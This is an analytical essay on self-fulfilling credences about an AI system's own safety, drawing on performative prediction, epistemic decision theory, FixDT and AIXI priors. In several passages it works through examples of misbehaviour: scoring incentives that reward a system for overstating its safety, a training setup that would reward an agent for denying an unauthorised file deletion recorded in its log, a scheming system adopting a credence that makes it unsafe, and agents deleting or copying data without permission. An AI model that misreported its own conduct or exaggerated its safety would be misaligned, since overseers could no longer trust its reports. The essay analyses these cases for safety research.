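Pettigrew's proof scores every credence in S both as if S were true and as if S were false. When the truth of S depends on the credence, some of these combinations of credence and truth value cannot occur. The results below are derived from the Brier score and are not findings of Greaves or Pettigrew. For each credence, the table gives the worst score that could occur while the system holds it. In the fourth row, the system is safe if its credence in S is at least 0.8, and unsafe otherwise.

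| How S depends on x | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.8 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence | 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Leap: f(x) = x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Promotion: f(x) = 1 − x | 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Safe only if x is at least 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Nothing known about f | 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1 |

When the credence doesn't affect whether S is true, the worst score for a credence of x is the larger of x² and (1 − x)², which is smallest at 1/2, as in the original proof. In Leap, a credence of 1 makes S certain to be true and a credence of 0 makes it certain to be false, so each guarantees a perfect score of 0, while 1/2 guarantees a score of 1/4. In Promotion, a system certain that it is safe is unsafe, and one certain that it is unsafe is safe. Both score 1, so 1/2 is the best choice.

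In the fourth row, credences of 0 and 1 are again perfectly accurate. A system with a credence of 1/2 is certain to be unsafe, so it gets a score of 1/4, which it could have avoided by moving in either direction. Accuracy is no basis for choosing between 0 and 1, although one makes the system safe and the other makes it unsafe.

The table follows from a general rule that a credence of 1/2 has the best worst-case score as long as no credence the system could hold would settle whether S is true. A credence of 1/2 scores 1/4 whether S is true or false. Any higher credence scores better if S is true and worse if S is false, so its worst case is better only if holding it guarantees that S is true. Likewise, a credence below 1/2 has a better worst case only if holding it guarantees that S is false.

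The argument is weaker than this suggests, because it works only if we ignore how probable each outcome is. In Leap, a system with a credence of 0.99 has a 1% chance of a score of 0.98, so the worst-case rule ranks it far below a system with a credence of 1/2. But the expected score for a credence of x is x(1 − x), which is only about 0.01 at 0.99 and reaches its worst value, 0.25, at 1/2. The worst-case rule would keep a system at 1/2 even if it could get very close to certainty without reaching it, which is a strange result for an argument about accuracy.

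Williamson's version of the argument does take account of probabilities, because it compares expected losses, and the same idea works with the Brier score. Suppose a developer knows only that a credence of 0.8 or more in S gives S a chance of at least 0.9. A credence of 0.9 then has an expected score of 0.09 at worst, while a credence of 1/2 still scores 0.25. The developer therefore has a reason to choose a credence other than 1/2, even without knowing the whole response function.

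If the developer knows nothing about f, the answer is again an even split on both versions. For all she knows, a credence of 1 would make the system unsafe and a credence of 0 would make it safe. For each x, f(x) could be anything from 0 to 1, so the worst expected score is once more the larger of x² and (1 − x)².

The argument therefore supports 1/2 without an examination of f only if S is independent of the credence or the developer knows nothing about the dependence. Known dependence may still favour 1/2, as it does in Promotion, but someone has to examine f to find out. Few developers know nothing about the dependence, since they can vary what a system believes about itself and observe what it does.

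### Scores for credences that nobody holds

A defender of the uniform prior could reply that we should score every credence against every possibility, including those that holding the credence would prevent. In Leap, a credence of 1 would then get a penalty of 1 for the possibility that S is false, even though no system with that credence is ever unsafe. The original proof would then work without changes.

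Carr discusses this way of scoring with a case that has the same structure as Leap. In Carr's case, someone's chance of doing a handstand equals her credence that she will do it. The leading accuracy arguments for the probability axioms and for conditionalization score credences at worlds where the person does not hold them. This is harmless if the truth is independent of the credence. It matters in the handstand case because only a credence of 0 or 1 is sure to be perfectly accurate, while conditionalization may require a credence of 1/2.

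This reply preserves the theorem but undermines the reason for caring about it. Carr points out that when a credence is scored at a world where nobody holds it, the score measures only the distance between a mathematical function and the truth, not the accuracy of anyone's belief. Pettigrew's reason for the uniform prior was that people who depart from it risk more inaccuracy than they need to, but in Leap a system with a credence of 1 risks none.

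Carr accepts that consequence and concludes that rational belief should fit the evidence rather than aim at accuracy in this sense. She regards shaping the world to fit a belief as a different activity. She thinks a credence of 1/2 in the handstand can be perfectly reasonable, because the evidence is symmetrical between success and failure, and it would be odd if it supported certainty of either one but nothing in between. Greaves concludes instead that only the two extremes are rational in such a case.

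Marxen's *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future* describes a case with less symmetrical evidence, which might help to settle this. A student called Sony will do badly in a hard course unless he finishes some unpleasant preparation. Whenever he is very confident that something will go badly, he can't bring himself to prepare. His history suggests a 50% chance that he will avoid this pessimism, so a credence of 1/2 that he will do badly seems right. Yet complete confidence that he will do badly would be more accurate. Its expected Brier score is near 0, because it would almost certainly come true, while a credence of 1/2 scores 0.25. If Sony chose his credence for its accuracy, he would therefore become confident that he will do badly, and that confidence would stop him from preparing.

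Marxen takes this to show that epistemic rationality does not aim at acquiring accuracy. The case is persuasive about the danger, but the figure of 1/2 is less secure. It is a good forecast while Sony does not know how confident he will become. Once he notices that he has settled on 1/2, he has reason to expect that he will prepare, since that credence is hardly pessimistic enough to stop him. He therefore has reason to lower his credence that he will do badly.

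For AI systems, asking who is choosing the credence can resolve part of this disagreement. A developer who decides what credence to build into a system is also deciding how the system will behave, so she should consider only the combinations of credence and outcome that could occur. A system asked to report what its evidence supports is closer to the position Carr describes. The balance of its evidence may give it good reason to answer 1/2, but the worst-case argument would add nothing to that reason.

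### Why the best score may reward exaggeration

A self-consistent credence seems a natural target, since a system that held it would be right about its own chances. At least one exists whenever f is continuous, that is, whenever a small change in the credence never makes the chance jump.

If the chance of S jumps as the agent's credence in S changes, there may be no credence that matches the chance it produces. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation of risky actions only if its credence in S is 1/2 or lower, and that it is certain to be safe if it asks and certain to be unsafe if it doesn't. Any credence up to 1/2 then makes S certain, and any higher credence makes S false, so no credence matches. The most accurate single credence in S is 1/2, even though S is certain to be true at that credence. Carr discusses a case of this kind involving a handstand, and notes that the person's most accurate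 pair of credences is 1/2 in success and 0 in failure, which breaks the rule that the two must sum to 1.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a proper scoring rule does not in general reward a self-consistent credence, even where one exists. Performative predictions influence what they predict. In their model, an expert (a person or an AI system) knows the response function and reports whatever has the best expected score once the report has had its effect.

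Take the response function f(x) = 0.5 + 0.2x. A system with no confidence in its safety has a 50% chance of being safe, and one with complete confidence has a 70% chance. Setting x = 0.5 + 0.2x gives a self-consistent credence of 0.625. The expected Brier score of a credence x is

f(x)(1 − x)² + (1 − f(x))x² = 0.5 − 0.8x + 0.6x²

The expected score is lowest at x = 0.8/1.2, or about 0.667, where the chance that S is true is about 0.633. The system therefore does best by overstating its safety by about 0.033. The expected score improves only slightly, from 0.2344 at the self-consistent credence to 0.2333, but a training process that rewards good scores would still push the system toward overstating its safety.

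Rewriting the expected score shows where the gain comes from:

f(x)(1 − f(x)) + (x − f(x))²

The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second how far the credence is from the chance. A system whose credence has no influence on the outcome can reduce only the second term, by being honest. If the credence does have influence, the system can also reduce the first term by making the outcome more predictable. Near a self-consistent credence, a small error adds very little to the second term, which squares it, and the gain in predictability is larger than this increase.

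The same calculation gives the size of the error. When the best credence lies strictly between 0 and 1, its distance from the chance equals the slope of f multiplied by its distance from 1/2. Here that is 0.2 × 0.167, or 0.033. The error can be much larger when the credence has more influence on the chance. With f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x, the self-consistent credence is 0.6, but the expected score is 0.3 − 0.1x, which keeps improving as x rises to 1. The system therefore gets its best expected score by being certain that it is safe, even though the chance that it is safe is then only 0.8.

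The system has an incentive to be predictable, whether or not that makes it safer. Suppose the chance that it is safe is f(x) = 0.3 + 0.2x, where x is its stated credence that it is safe. The self-consistent credence is 0.375, but the system scores best by stating 0.333. Exaggerating its doubts in this way slightly lowers the chance that it is safe, from 0.375 to 0.367.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show that if a smooth response function is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, a best report strictly between the extremes almost never matches the chance it produces. They simulated predictions over five outcomes with randomly chosen linear responses. Across 948 completed runs, the average distance between the best report and the true distribution was 0.10. Real AI systems may show errors of this size more or less often, since their response functions are not drawn at random.

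For a question with two answers, such as whether S is true, a designer who knows a limit on how steeply f can change can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close to the chance as she likes. But such a rule has to reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, so a system that learned from it might be less accurate at the others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. So an evaluator who asks a system for its credences in the four types from earlier, instead of a single credence in S, cannot solve the problem by choosing a better scoring rule.

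The developer can avoid this incentive by observing the chance of the outcome, holding that value fixed while moving the system's credence to match it, and repeating with the new chance, rather than letting the system optimise its credence and the outcome together. With f(x) = 0.5 + 0.2x and a starting credence of 0.9, the credence moves to 0.68, then 0.636, then 0.627, and approaches 0.625. Training a system on records of its past conduct, releasing it and training it again on the new records would roughly follow this procedure. Rewarding the system for accurate forecasts of what it is about to do would leave the incentive in place, because it could raise its score by changing what it does.

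Repetition does not always work. In Promotion, a system that starts at 0.9 keeps alternating between 0.9 and 0.1. In Leap, it stays wherever it starts, so every round would confirm the expectation of an agent that begins by expecting to do harm.

### When an outside forecast has the same effect

Once an outside evaluator's forecast reaches the system, its training data, or the people who decide how to deploy it, she can no longer treat S as independent of her credence. The response function then describes how her forecast affects S.

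A prediction about an agent can affect its behavior if the agent reads it. An agent that finds a report predicting that it will break its rules may take the report as a description of what it is like. A prediction can also affect later systems through their training data, though this takes longer. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of text about misbehaving or well-behaved AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves, so a widely copied forecast could help to bring about what it predicts.

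Forecasts most commonly affect their own accuracy through deployment decisions, which they are usually meant to influence. Suppose an agent has a 0.95 chance of getting through the year without serious harm if a person approves its risky actions, and a 0.6 chance otherwise. The company requires approval if the evaluator puts the chance of a harmless year below 0.8. Any forecast below 0.8 then makes the actual chance 0.95, and any forecast of 0.8 or more makes it 0.6, so no number the evaluator gives can be correct.

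*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem for forecasts of Covid-19. A forecast of many cases leads officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. The paper proposes making a separate forecast for each decision people might take. Our evaluator would give 0.95 with approval and 0.6 without it, and both figures would be correct whatever the company did. Since S refers to a stated set of deployment situations, she can get the same result by including the safeguards in the statement.

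Conditional forecasts remove the dependence only if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. If the evaluator's report also enters the system's training data, the chance of harm without approval might depend on what she wrote. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome.

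Even when it does, ordinary scoring can reward a false forecast. Suppose a less strict company drops the approval step whenever the forecast without approval is at least 0.55. An honest evaluator says 0.6, the company drops the step, and her expected Brier score is 0.24. If she says 0.5 instead, the company keeps the step and scores only her forecast with approval, 0.95, which gives her a better expected score of 0.0475. Nobody discovers that her forecast of 0.5 was wrong, because the company never drops the step.

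One remedy is for the company to choose at random, giving every option some chance, so that any forecast might be tested. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) attributes this result to Chen and colleagues. A company could hardly accept this remedy if one option is to release a system it believes is dangerous. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead has several forecasters compete. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the distribution it brings about, so that the forecaster gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable.

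Making these forecasts accurate would not make them desirable. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them. He counts predictions as accurate, roughly, if a given set of tests cannot distinguish predicted outcomes from real ones. This is a weaker standard than requiring every forecast to equal the probability it produces. But he also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast that a new generation of agents will be unsafe could be accurate by any standard because training the agents on it made them unsafe.

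## Choosing among credences that would each turn out correct

In Leap, the chance of S equals the AI system's credence in S. A system that is certain it will be safe and one that is certain it will be unsafe are therefore both perfectly accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the safe one.

The tie can also arise with a response function less neat than the one in Leap. Suppose the agent that moves a hospital's records has a 0.1 chance of being safe if its credence in S is 0.4 or less, and a 0.9 chance if its credence is 0.6 or more, and the chance rises linearly in between. The self-consistent credences are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The expected Brier score is 0.25 at 0.5 but 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so an agent with credence 0.1, which will probably lose records, has the same expected accuracy as one with credence 0.9, which probably won't.

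### Evidential, causal and deliberational theories

Epistemic decision theory treats adopting a credence like choosing an action, with accuracy as the only goal. Its main versions disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating expected accuracy.

The evidential version uses the probability of S given that the system holds the credence in question. The causal version depends on what would happen if the system adopted that credence. In Leap, both versions permit only credences of 0 and 1.

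The evidential and causal calculations can disagree in cases like Arrogance, where a credence is a sign of the outcome without causing it. Suppose careful training always produces a safe model and leaves it with a credence of 0.6 in S, while careless training produces a safe model half the time and leaves it with a credence of 0.8. A model doesn't know which training it had and thinks the two equally likely. The evidential calculation favors 0.6, which has an expected score of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for 0.8 (lower is better). On the causal calculation, the chance of S is 0.75 whatever the model believes, because the training is already over. This favors 0.8, which has an expected score of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

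Greaves also discusses a deliberational theory, adapted from work on practical decisions by Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius. A person calculates the expected accuracy of the available credences, adjusts her own, and calculates again until she has no reason to change it. In Leap, the theory permits any credence, because an agent that keeps adjusting its credence to match the chance stays where it started.

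The hospital agent would settle at 0.9 if it started just above 1/2 and at 0.1 if it started just below. An AI system's starting credence comes from its training, so under the deliberational theory, whether the system ends up safe or dangerous depends on the credence its training happened to instil.

### How the pursuit of accuracy can reward ignoring evidence

Two of Greaves's other cases suggest that something is wrong with treating credences as means to accuracy. In Embezzlement, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has stolen money, and she also has to judge whether the statements in some files are true. The colleague predicts her beliefs very reliably. The more confident he expected her to be of his guilt, the more likely he was to have scrambled the files, using coin tosses to decide which statements to replace with their negations.

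Suppose there are ten statements. If Charlie is certain of his guilt, he has almost certainly scrambled the files, and she can do no better than a credence of 1/2 in each statement, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain of his innocence, she gets a penalty of 1 for that mistake, but the files are reliable and she makes no others. The evidential theory therefore recommends believing him innocent. The causal theory does not, because he has already either scrambled the files or left them alone, and changing her mind now would not make them more reliable.

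Imps blocks this escape by making the influence causal. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and if her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of them will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2. If she matches her other credences to these chances, the expected total of her penalties is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

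Believing her eyes carries an inaccuracy penalty of 2.5, as in Embezzlement, while denying that the child is there carries a penalty of 1. Now the causal theory also recommends denial. With n other children, the penalty for full belief is n/4, so denial has the lower penalty only if n is more than four.

An AI agent could face a similar bribe. Suppose its log shows that it deleted a customer's file without permission. If it accepts this, it becomes hesitant and has a 50% chance of finishing each of its next ten tasks. If it denies the deletion, it finishes all ten. A training process that added up the scores for all eleven credences, one about the deletion and ten about the tasks, would reward the agent for denying what is in its log.

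### Credences that fit the world

In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein reply that the bribe example conflates the act of adopting a credence with the state of having it. An act is good if it causes what one wants, whereas a credal state is good if it fits the world, and is no better for having changed the world to fit.

They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is his, and changing the list would not correct it. Credences are like the detective's record, which is itself mistaken if it says "butter" when he bought margarine.

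Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She has evidence that there is a child in front of her and knows that the other ten are coming out, so she can tell that certainty about all eleven would fit the world better than her own credences do. If she actually became certain of the first child, she would lose accuracy, but only because changing her mind would make the others less likely to come out. Konek and Levinstein count a person as epistemically irrational if she prefers another credal state to her own, or ought to prefer it given her evidence. By this test, Emily is epistemically irrational unless she believes that the child in front of her is there.

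When a system knows both its credence in a single proposition and its response function, the test requires only that the credence be self-consistent. It permits any credence in Leap but only 1/2 in Promotion. The test also rules out the exaggeration that proper scores can reward. With f(x) = 0.5 + 0.2x, it permits the self-consistent credence of 0.625 but not the credence of about 0.667 that had the best expected score.

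When the chance jumps as the credence changes, there may be no credence that passes. Konek and Levinstein accept this and offer a practical parallel, in which a machine detects which of two buttons Betsy prefers and makes that one pay less. They conclude that being rational is sometimes impossible.

Their distinction convincingly explains what is wrong with taking the bribe. It doesn't help with the hospital agent, since 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all pass. They say that epistemic rationality concerns which credences to avoid, rather than what to do. Choosing which of these credences to train into the agent is an act, so on their account the developer has to justify the choice by its results, like any other design decision.

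### Carr's conflict and Joyce's reply

Carr draws a more pessimistic conclusion about accuracy from the handstand case, which has the same structure as Leap. Both the causal and the evidential calculation permit only a credence of 0 or 1 in that case, but conditionalization can require 1/2. It requires 1/2 if that was the person's credence in success, conditional on her chance of success equaling her credence, before she learned that the two would be equal.

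One way to avoid the problem is to deny that a rational person would ever have had that conditional credence of 1/2. Carr answers that the person could have good evidence for it. They may have noticed that they are usually unsure of themselves in such situations, or neuroscientists may have told them so after scanning their brain. Records showing that earlier copies settled near 1/2 and were safe about half the time could give an AI system similar evidence. It would be strange if rationality required the system to ignore those records.

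Another option is to judge a credence by how close it is to the chance instead of the truth, which would make every credence in Leap equally good. Carr objects with a case in which a credence of 0.79 makes the chance 0.79, but any other credence makes the chance differ from it by 0.5. This standard would require a credence of 0.79, yet nothing in the evidence seems to support that number.

The same case is awkward for Konek and Levinstein, whose test also permits only 0.79. They could reply that once a person holds 0.79 and knows it, her evidence supports that figure, because she knows the chance. Carr is asking what the evidence supports before the person settles on a credence. Both questions are legitimate, but a system that has not yet settled has no basis for 0.79 except that this credence would match the chance if the system held it.

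Carr also objects more broadly that if rational people sometimes have to give up accuracy, accuracy cannot explain why they should follow rules such as conditionalization. Konek and Levinstein answer with an analogy about birthday presents. One way to give someone what she wants is to buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. Another is to find out what she wants and buy that. The pill may produce a match more reliably, but finding out what she wants is still a good way to match the present to her wishes. They think epistemic rules are likewise good means to accuracy, provided that the credence is adjusted to the world. This seems a fair answer, though it means that the goal is not simply to be as accurate as possible.

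Carr reports that Joyce also separates acts from states. Joyce draws an analogy with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a smaller sum in a second box. Causal decision theorists say that the player should take both boxes, since the contents are already fixed. But before the prediction, they would take a pill that would make them choose only the closed box. They would consider taking the pill rational, but the later choice irrational. Similarly, it might be worth acquiring a credence that is itself defective.

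This reply can be read as an appeal to ratification. An option is ratifiable if a person who learned that she had chosen it would still think it at least as good as the alternatives. Emily's denial of the child is not ratifiable when she judges credences by their fit. Carr objects that the analogy fails for the handstand. Someone who becomes certain of success ends up with a coherent credence that matches the chance, so nothing is wrong with her final state. The only possible complaint is that she got there by violating conditionalization, but then, under Joyce's distinction, the same change of mind would have to be both recommended and condemned. Ratification can rule out defective credences, but every credence in Leap is ratifiable, so it gives no reason to choose one over another there either.

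### Letting value break the tie

FixDT, short for fixed-point decision theory, gives the choice to value. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant named it, and several researchers on the foundations of AI agents contributed to it. An ordinary agent starts with a single prior. A FixDT agent starts with a function that takes any probability distribution it might adopt and returns the distribution that would be correct if it did. The response function f is a simple example. The agent has to satisfy two requirements:

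- The distribution it adopts must be self-consistent.
- Among the self-consistent distributions, it must adopt one with the highest expected utility.

If losing records counts as a loss of 100 and nothing else matters, the hospital agent expects a loss of 90 at a credence of 0.1, 50 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9, so it adopts 0.9. When beliefs make no difference to the facts, the function returns the same distribution whatever the agent believes. Only that distribution is self-consistent, so the agent's wishes don't affect what it believes.

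The table compares the credences in S that the theories permit, assuming that the system knows f and prefers to be safe.

| Case | Causal theory | Konek and Levinstein | FixDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 0 or 1 | any | 1 |
| Hospital agent | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f(x) = 0.5 + 0.2x | about 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Under FixDT, honesty takes priority over consequences. In the bottom row, a credence of 1 would raise the chance of safety from 0.625 to 0.7, but the agent is not allowed to adopt it because it would be overconfident.

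In practice, a FixDT agent may also never discover a better credence. Suppose the hospital agent wrongly believes that 0.1 is its only self-consistent credence. It adopts 0.1 and loses the records about nine times in ten, which confirms its forecast. It never tries 0.9, because it believes that 0.9 would be inaccurate. It might infer its mistake from what happens at other credences, but the self-consistency requirement also limits which of those it can try.

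In philosophy, Antill (2016) similarly argues in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* that when a belief is self-fulfilling, we should believe whatever would be best if true. For example, if a hungry child's expectation of being fed will lead her parent to feed her, she should believe that she will be fed.

Antill denies that this is wishful thinking. He distinguishes pragmatic reasons for a belief, which show that having the belief would be useful, from optimistic reasons, which show that its being true would be good. An agent has a pragmatic reason to believe it will be safe if a customer will pay more for a confident agent. It has an optimistic reason if patients would keep their records as a result of its being safe. Antill rejects pragmatic reasons for belief, even where any belief would come true. He thinks optimistic reasons can be real, evidence-like grounds in these cases, because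 the believer is deciding what will be true, much as someone who forms an intention decides what she will do.

He counts a belief as self-fulfilling only if it is enough to make its content true and the content is true because of the belief. Raising the probability is not enough, which excludes the hospital agent, since confidence gives it only a 0.9 chance of safety. The second condition excludes an agent with excellent self-knowledge that might be safe whenever it believes it will be, because it notices the facts that make it safe. Its belief would not produce its safety, so optimistic reasons would not apply.

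Both views also depend on whose values determine the choice. Under FixDT, the agent maximises its own utility. A scheming system in Leap that preferred an outcome in which S is false would adopt a credence of 0 and satisfy every requirement of the theory. Using value to break the tie produces a safe system only if the system, or the developer who chooses for it, already wants the safe outcome.

### Critics of self-fulfilling belief

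Some philosophers deny that self-fulfilling beliefs are really beliefs. They argue that a belief has to depend on the facts, whereas here the facts depend on the belief. If they are right, the usual norms of belief would not apply. Antill replies that the objection confuses two kinds of dependence. Whether a belief is correct depends on the facts, even when the belief caused those facts.

Others accept that these are beliefs but deny that self-fulfilment makes them rational. Carr describes a case from the philosopher Selim Berker in which a patient will recover if she believes she will, but 80% of people with her illness do not recover. Intuitively, she isn't required to believe she will recover just because the belief would then be true. This intuition is reasonable while she is undecided. It is weaker once she believes she will recover and knows that this belief will make her recover, because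 she then has more specific evidence about herself than the 80% figure for patients in general.

The critics are right that knowing a credence would match the outcome if adopted is not evidence for one outcome over the other. If a system in Leap adopts a credence of 1 in its own safety because that credence would turn out correct, it could have given the same reason for concluding that it is dangerous.

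### When the belief is not self-fulfilling after all

Suppose a system holds a credence of 1 in S because it thinks the belief is self-fulfilling, but its chance of being safe is 0.6 whatever it believes. Its expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. A credence of 0.6 would have an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

The practical loss may be larger. Suppose asking a person for confirmation means a loss of 1 but would prevent a loss of 50 if S is false. The system should then ask whenever its credence in S is below 0.98. A system with a credence of 1 never asks, and its expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20. It also can't learn from warning signs by conditionalization, because under Bayes' theorem a prior of 0 for "not safe" stays at 0 however strongly the evidence points to danger, as long as the evidence was possible for a safe system.

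Even slight doubt about self-fulfilment changes what the theories recommend. Let q be the probability that the system is in Leap, and suppose that otherwise its chance of safety is 0.6 regardless. The overall chance is then

f(x) = qx + 0.6(1 − q)

If the probability q of being in Leap is below 1, the only self-consistent credence is 0.6. A FixDT agent 99% sure of being in Leap would therefore have to adopt 0.6, although a credence of 1 would give it a 0.996 chance of being safe. The causal theory errs in the opposite direction. The expected loss is 0.4(1 − q) from a credence of 1 and 0.24 from a credence of 0.6, so the first is smaller whenever q is above 0.4. The theory can therefore favour complete certainty even when the belief is more likely than not to have no effect.

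The hospital agent's choice is less fragile. If it has a credence of 0.1 that its chance of safety is 0.6 regardless of what it believes, its high self-consistent credence falls only from 0.9 to 0.87, and its low one rises only from 0.1 to 0.15. It can still choose between a confident credence and a pessimistic one, and neither involves certainty.

A developer can easily test a claim of complete self-fulfilment. She trains a version of the system to hold a credence of 1 in S and runs it through the whole set of situations several times. One unsafe run refutes the claim. If the chance of a safe run were 0.6 and the runs were independent, the system would get through ten runs without a failure only about 0.6% of the time. Even if every run is safe, this doesn't show that the confidence caused the safe behaviour, so she also needs to test a version trained the same way except with a lower credence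 in S.

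## Agents that predict their own actions

The theories of self-fulfilling credence all assume that an agent can have a credence about what it will do. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny this for an agent that is still making up its mind. In Levi's phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, a system has no credence about whether it will take a safe action or an unsafe one while it is choosing between them.

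### Betting on one's own choice

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* examines the main argument that it does, which links credences to bets. On one traditional definition, a person's credence in a proposition is the highest price she would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the proposition is true. The definition fails when she bets on her own choice, because she can win the bet by making that choice.

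Suppose an agent puts a value of 10 on deleting some files at once and 8 on asking a person first. Someone offers it a bet that pays 5 if it asks. At a price of 1, the agent does best to buy the bet and then ask, since 8 + 5 − 1 = 12, which is more than the 10 it gets from deleting. It would pay anything up to 3, which suggests a credence of 3/5 that it will ask. If the bet pays 100, it would pay up to 98, which suggests a credence of 0.98. The agent buys the bet whenever the payout minus the price is more than 2, the difference in value between deleting and asking, so the most it would pay reflects its preferences rather than how likely it thinks it is to ask.

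Spohn and Levi also argue that such a credence would be useless. White agrees in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, giving the example of someone who is deciding whether to get up. This person judges that she will probably stay in bed and takes that as a reason to get up. The more the reason persuades her, the less likely she is to stay in bed, which weakens the reason.

Rabinowicz concludes that an agent can predict its own choice while deliberating about it. The betting argument seems to show only that bets are a bad way to measure an agent's credence about its own choice. Offering a doctor a large sum if her patient recovers might change the treatment, but she already had an opinion about the patient's chances.

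Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also rejects the thesis and warns that gaps in a person's credences would cause trouble for conditional probability, conditionalization and decision theory. For example, an agent's credence in the hypothesis S should be an average of its credence given that it asks and its credence given that it deletes, weighted by how likely it thinks each action is. If it has no such weights while deciding whether to ask, it has no credence in its own safety over any set of situations that includes this one.

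James Joyce, who proposed the separation of acts from states discussed earlier, also allows credences about one's own choices. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) treats much of his disagreement with the other side as verbal. It finds that the opposing thesis holds if betting behaviour defines credence, as it did for the philosopher Frank Ramsey, but fails under a trivial extension of Ramsey's model. This reading has some merit. As *Prediction and Decision* (2026) points out, a decision, like a prediction, leaves a person with a view of her future, but that view rests on her reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. People can reasonably disagree about whether to call it a credence.

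The dispute is partly substantive, though. Levi defended the thesis in a reply to Rabinowicz, and Vavova argues in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek overlooks its most plausible version. She asks whether people who are deliberating can rationally take account of evidence about what they are likely to do. AI systems can have plenty of such evidence. Suppose an agent learns that earlier copies of itself deleted files without asking in 30% of similar cases. The agent then has good reason to distrust its own judgement and let a person decide, but no reason to delete the files.

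### Predicting later choices

Even if Spohn and Levi are right, their argument covers only the choice an agent is making now. White notes that it doesn't apply to predictions about later choices, and that Levi emphasises this. In one of White's examples, a man knows that phone calls with his mother usually end with him saying something cruel. Calling and being kind would be best, but not calling is better than calling and being cruel. His prediction about how he will behave is therefore relevant to whether he should call her.

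An AI agent deciding whether to start moving a hospital's records faces a choice with the same structure. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10, abandoning it halfway is worth −50 and never starting is worth 0. Let p be the agent's credence that it will finish if it starts. Starting then has an expected value of 10p − 50(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 5/6, so the agent needs a prior about its own later conduct to make this decision well.

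White also describes a misuse of self-prediction. A man who comes into some money says that he will probably gamble it away, as if he had no control over it. White argues that people may plan around their expected failings but may not exploit them to get something they would have to give up if they were better people. An agent that expects to break a rule next week by copying customer data could properly ask its developer to remove its access, but it could not properly argue that it might as well copy the data today, while storage is cheap, because it will do so anyway.

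S is mostly a claim about later conduct, so the thesis does little to rule out a system having a credence in S. The harder questions are how that credence, or a prior about what follows from each action, affects what the system does.

### A prior that keeps an agent on one policy

AIXI, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. It gives some prior weight to every computable environment, updates on what it observes and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Although AIXI has no beliefs about itself, its prior can completely determine how it acts.

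Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this with what they call the dogmatic prior. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of actions and observations, and rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π, any prior ξ of the kind AIXI uses, and any number ε above 0, there is another such prior, ξ′, under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed π so far and the expected future reward from following π is above ε under ξ.

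The proof constructs an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays nothing for ever after the first departure. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

With ε = 0.1, the agent considers the trap ν ten times as credible as the ordinary prior ξ, so it gives them credences of 10/11 and 1/11. Departing from π yields no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected reward is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. Following π has an expected reward above 0.1, so the agent stays with π even if another policy would get the maximum reward. As long as it follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so the odds stay at ten to one and the agent never learns whether another policy is better.

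This works for any computable policy, cautious or reckless. If π always asks for permission, the agent will look safe, but only because it expects a bad outcome if it doesn't ask. The theorem's guarantee no longer holds once the expected reward from π falls to ε or below, since the agent then has little to lose by trying something else. An agent that expects its developer to shut it down soon might be in that position.

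Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps. Under this prior, the environment scrambles the agent's actions with a string of random bits before responding to them. Averaged over all strings, every action has the same expected result, so every policy is optimal and the agent's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. They admit that this prior is unnatural, but it shows that a prior can treat all actions equally and still give an agent no reason to behave well.

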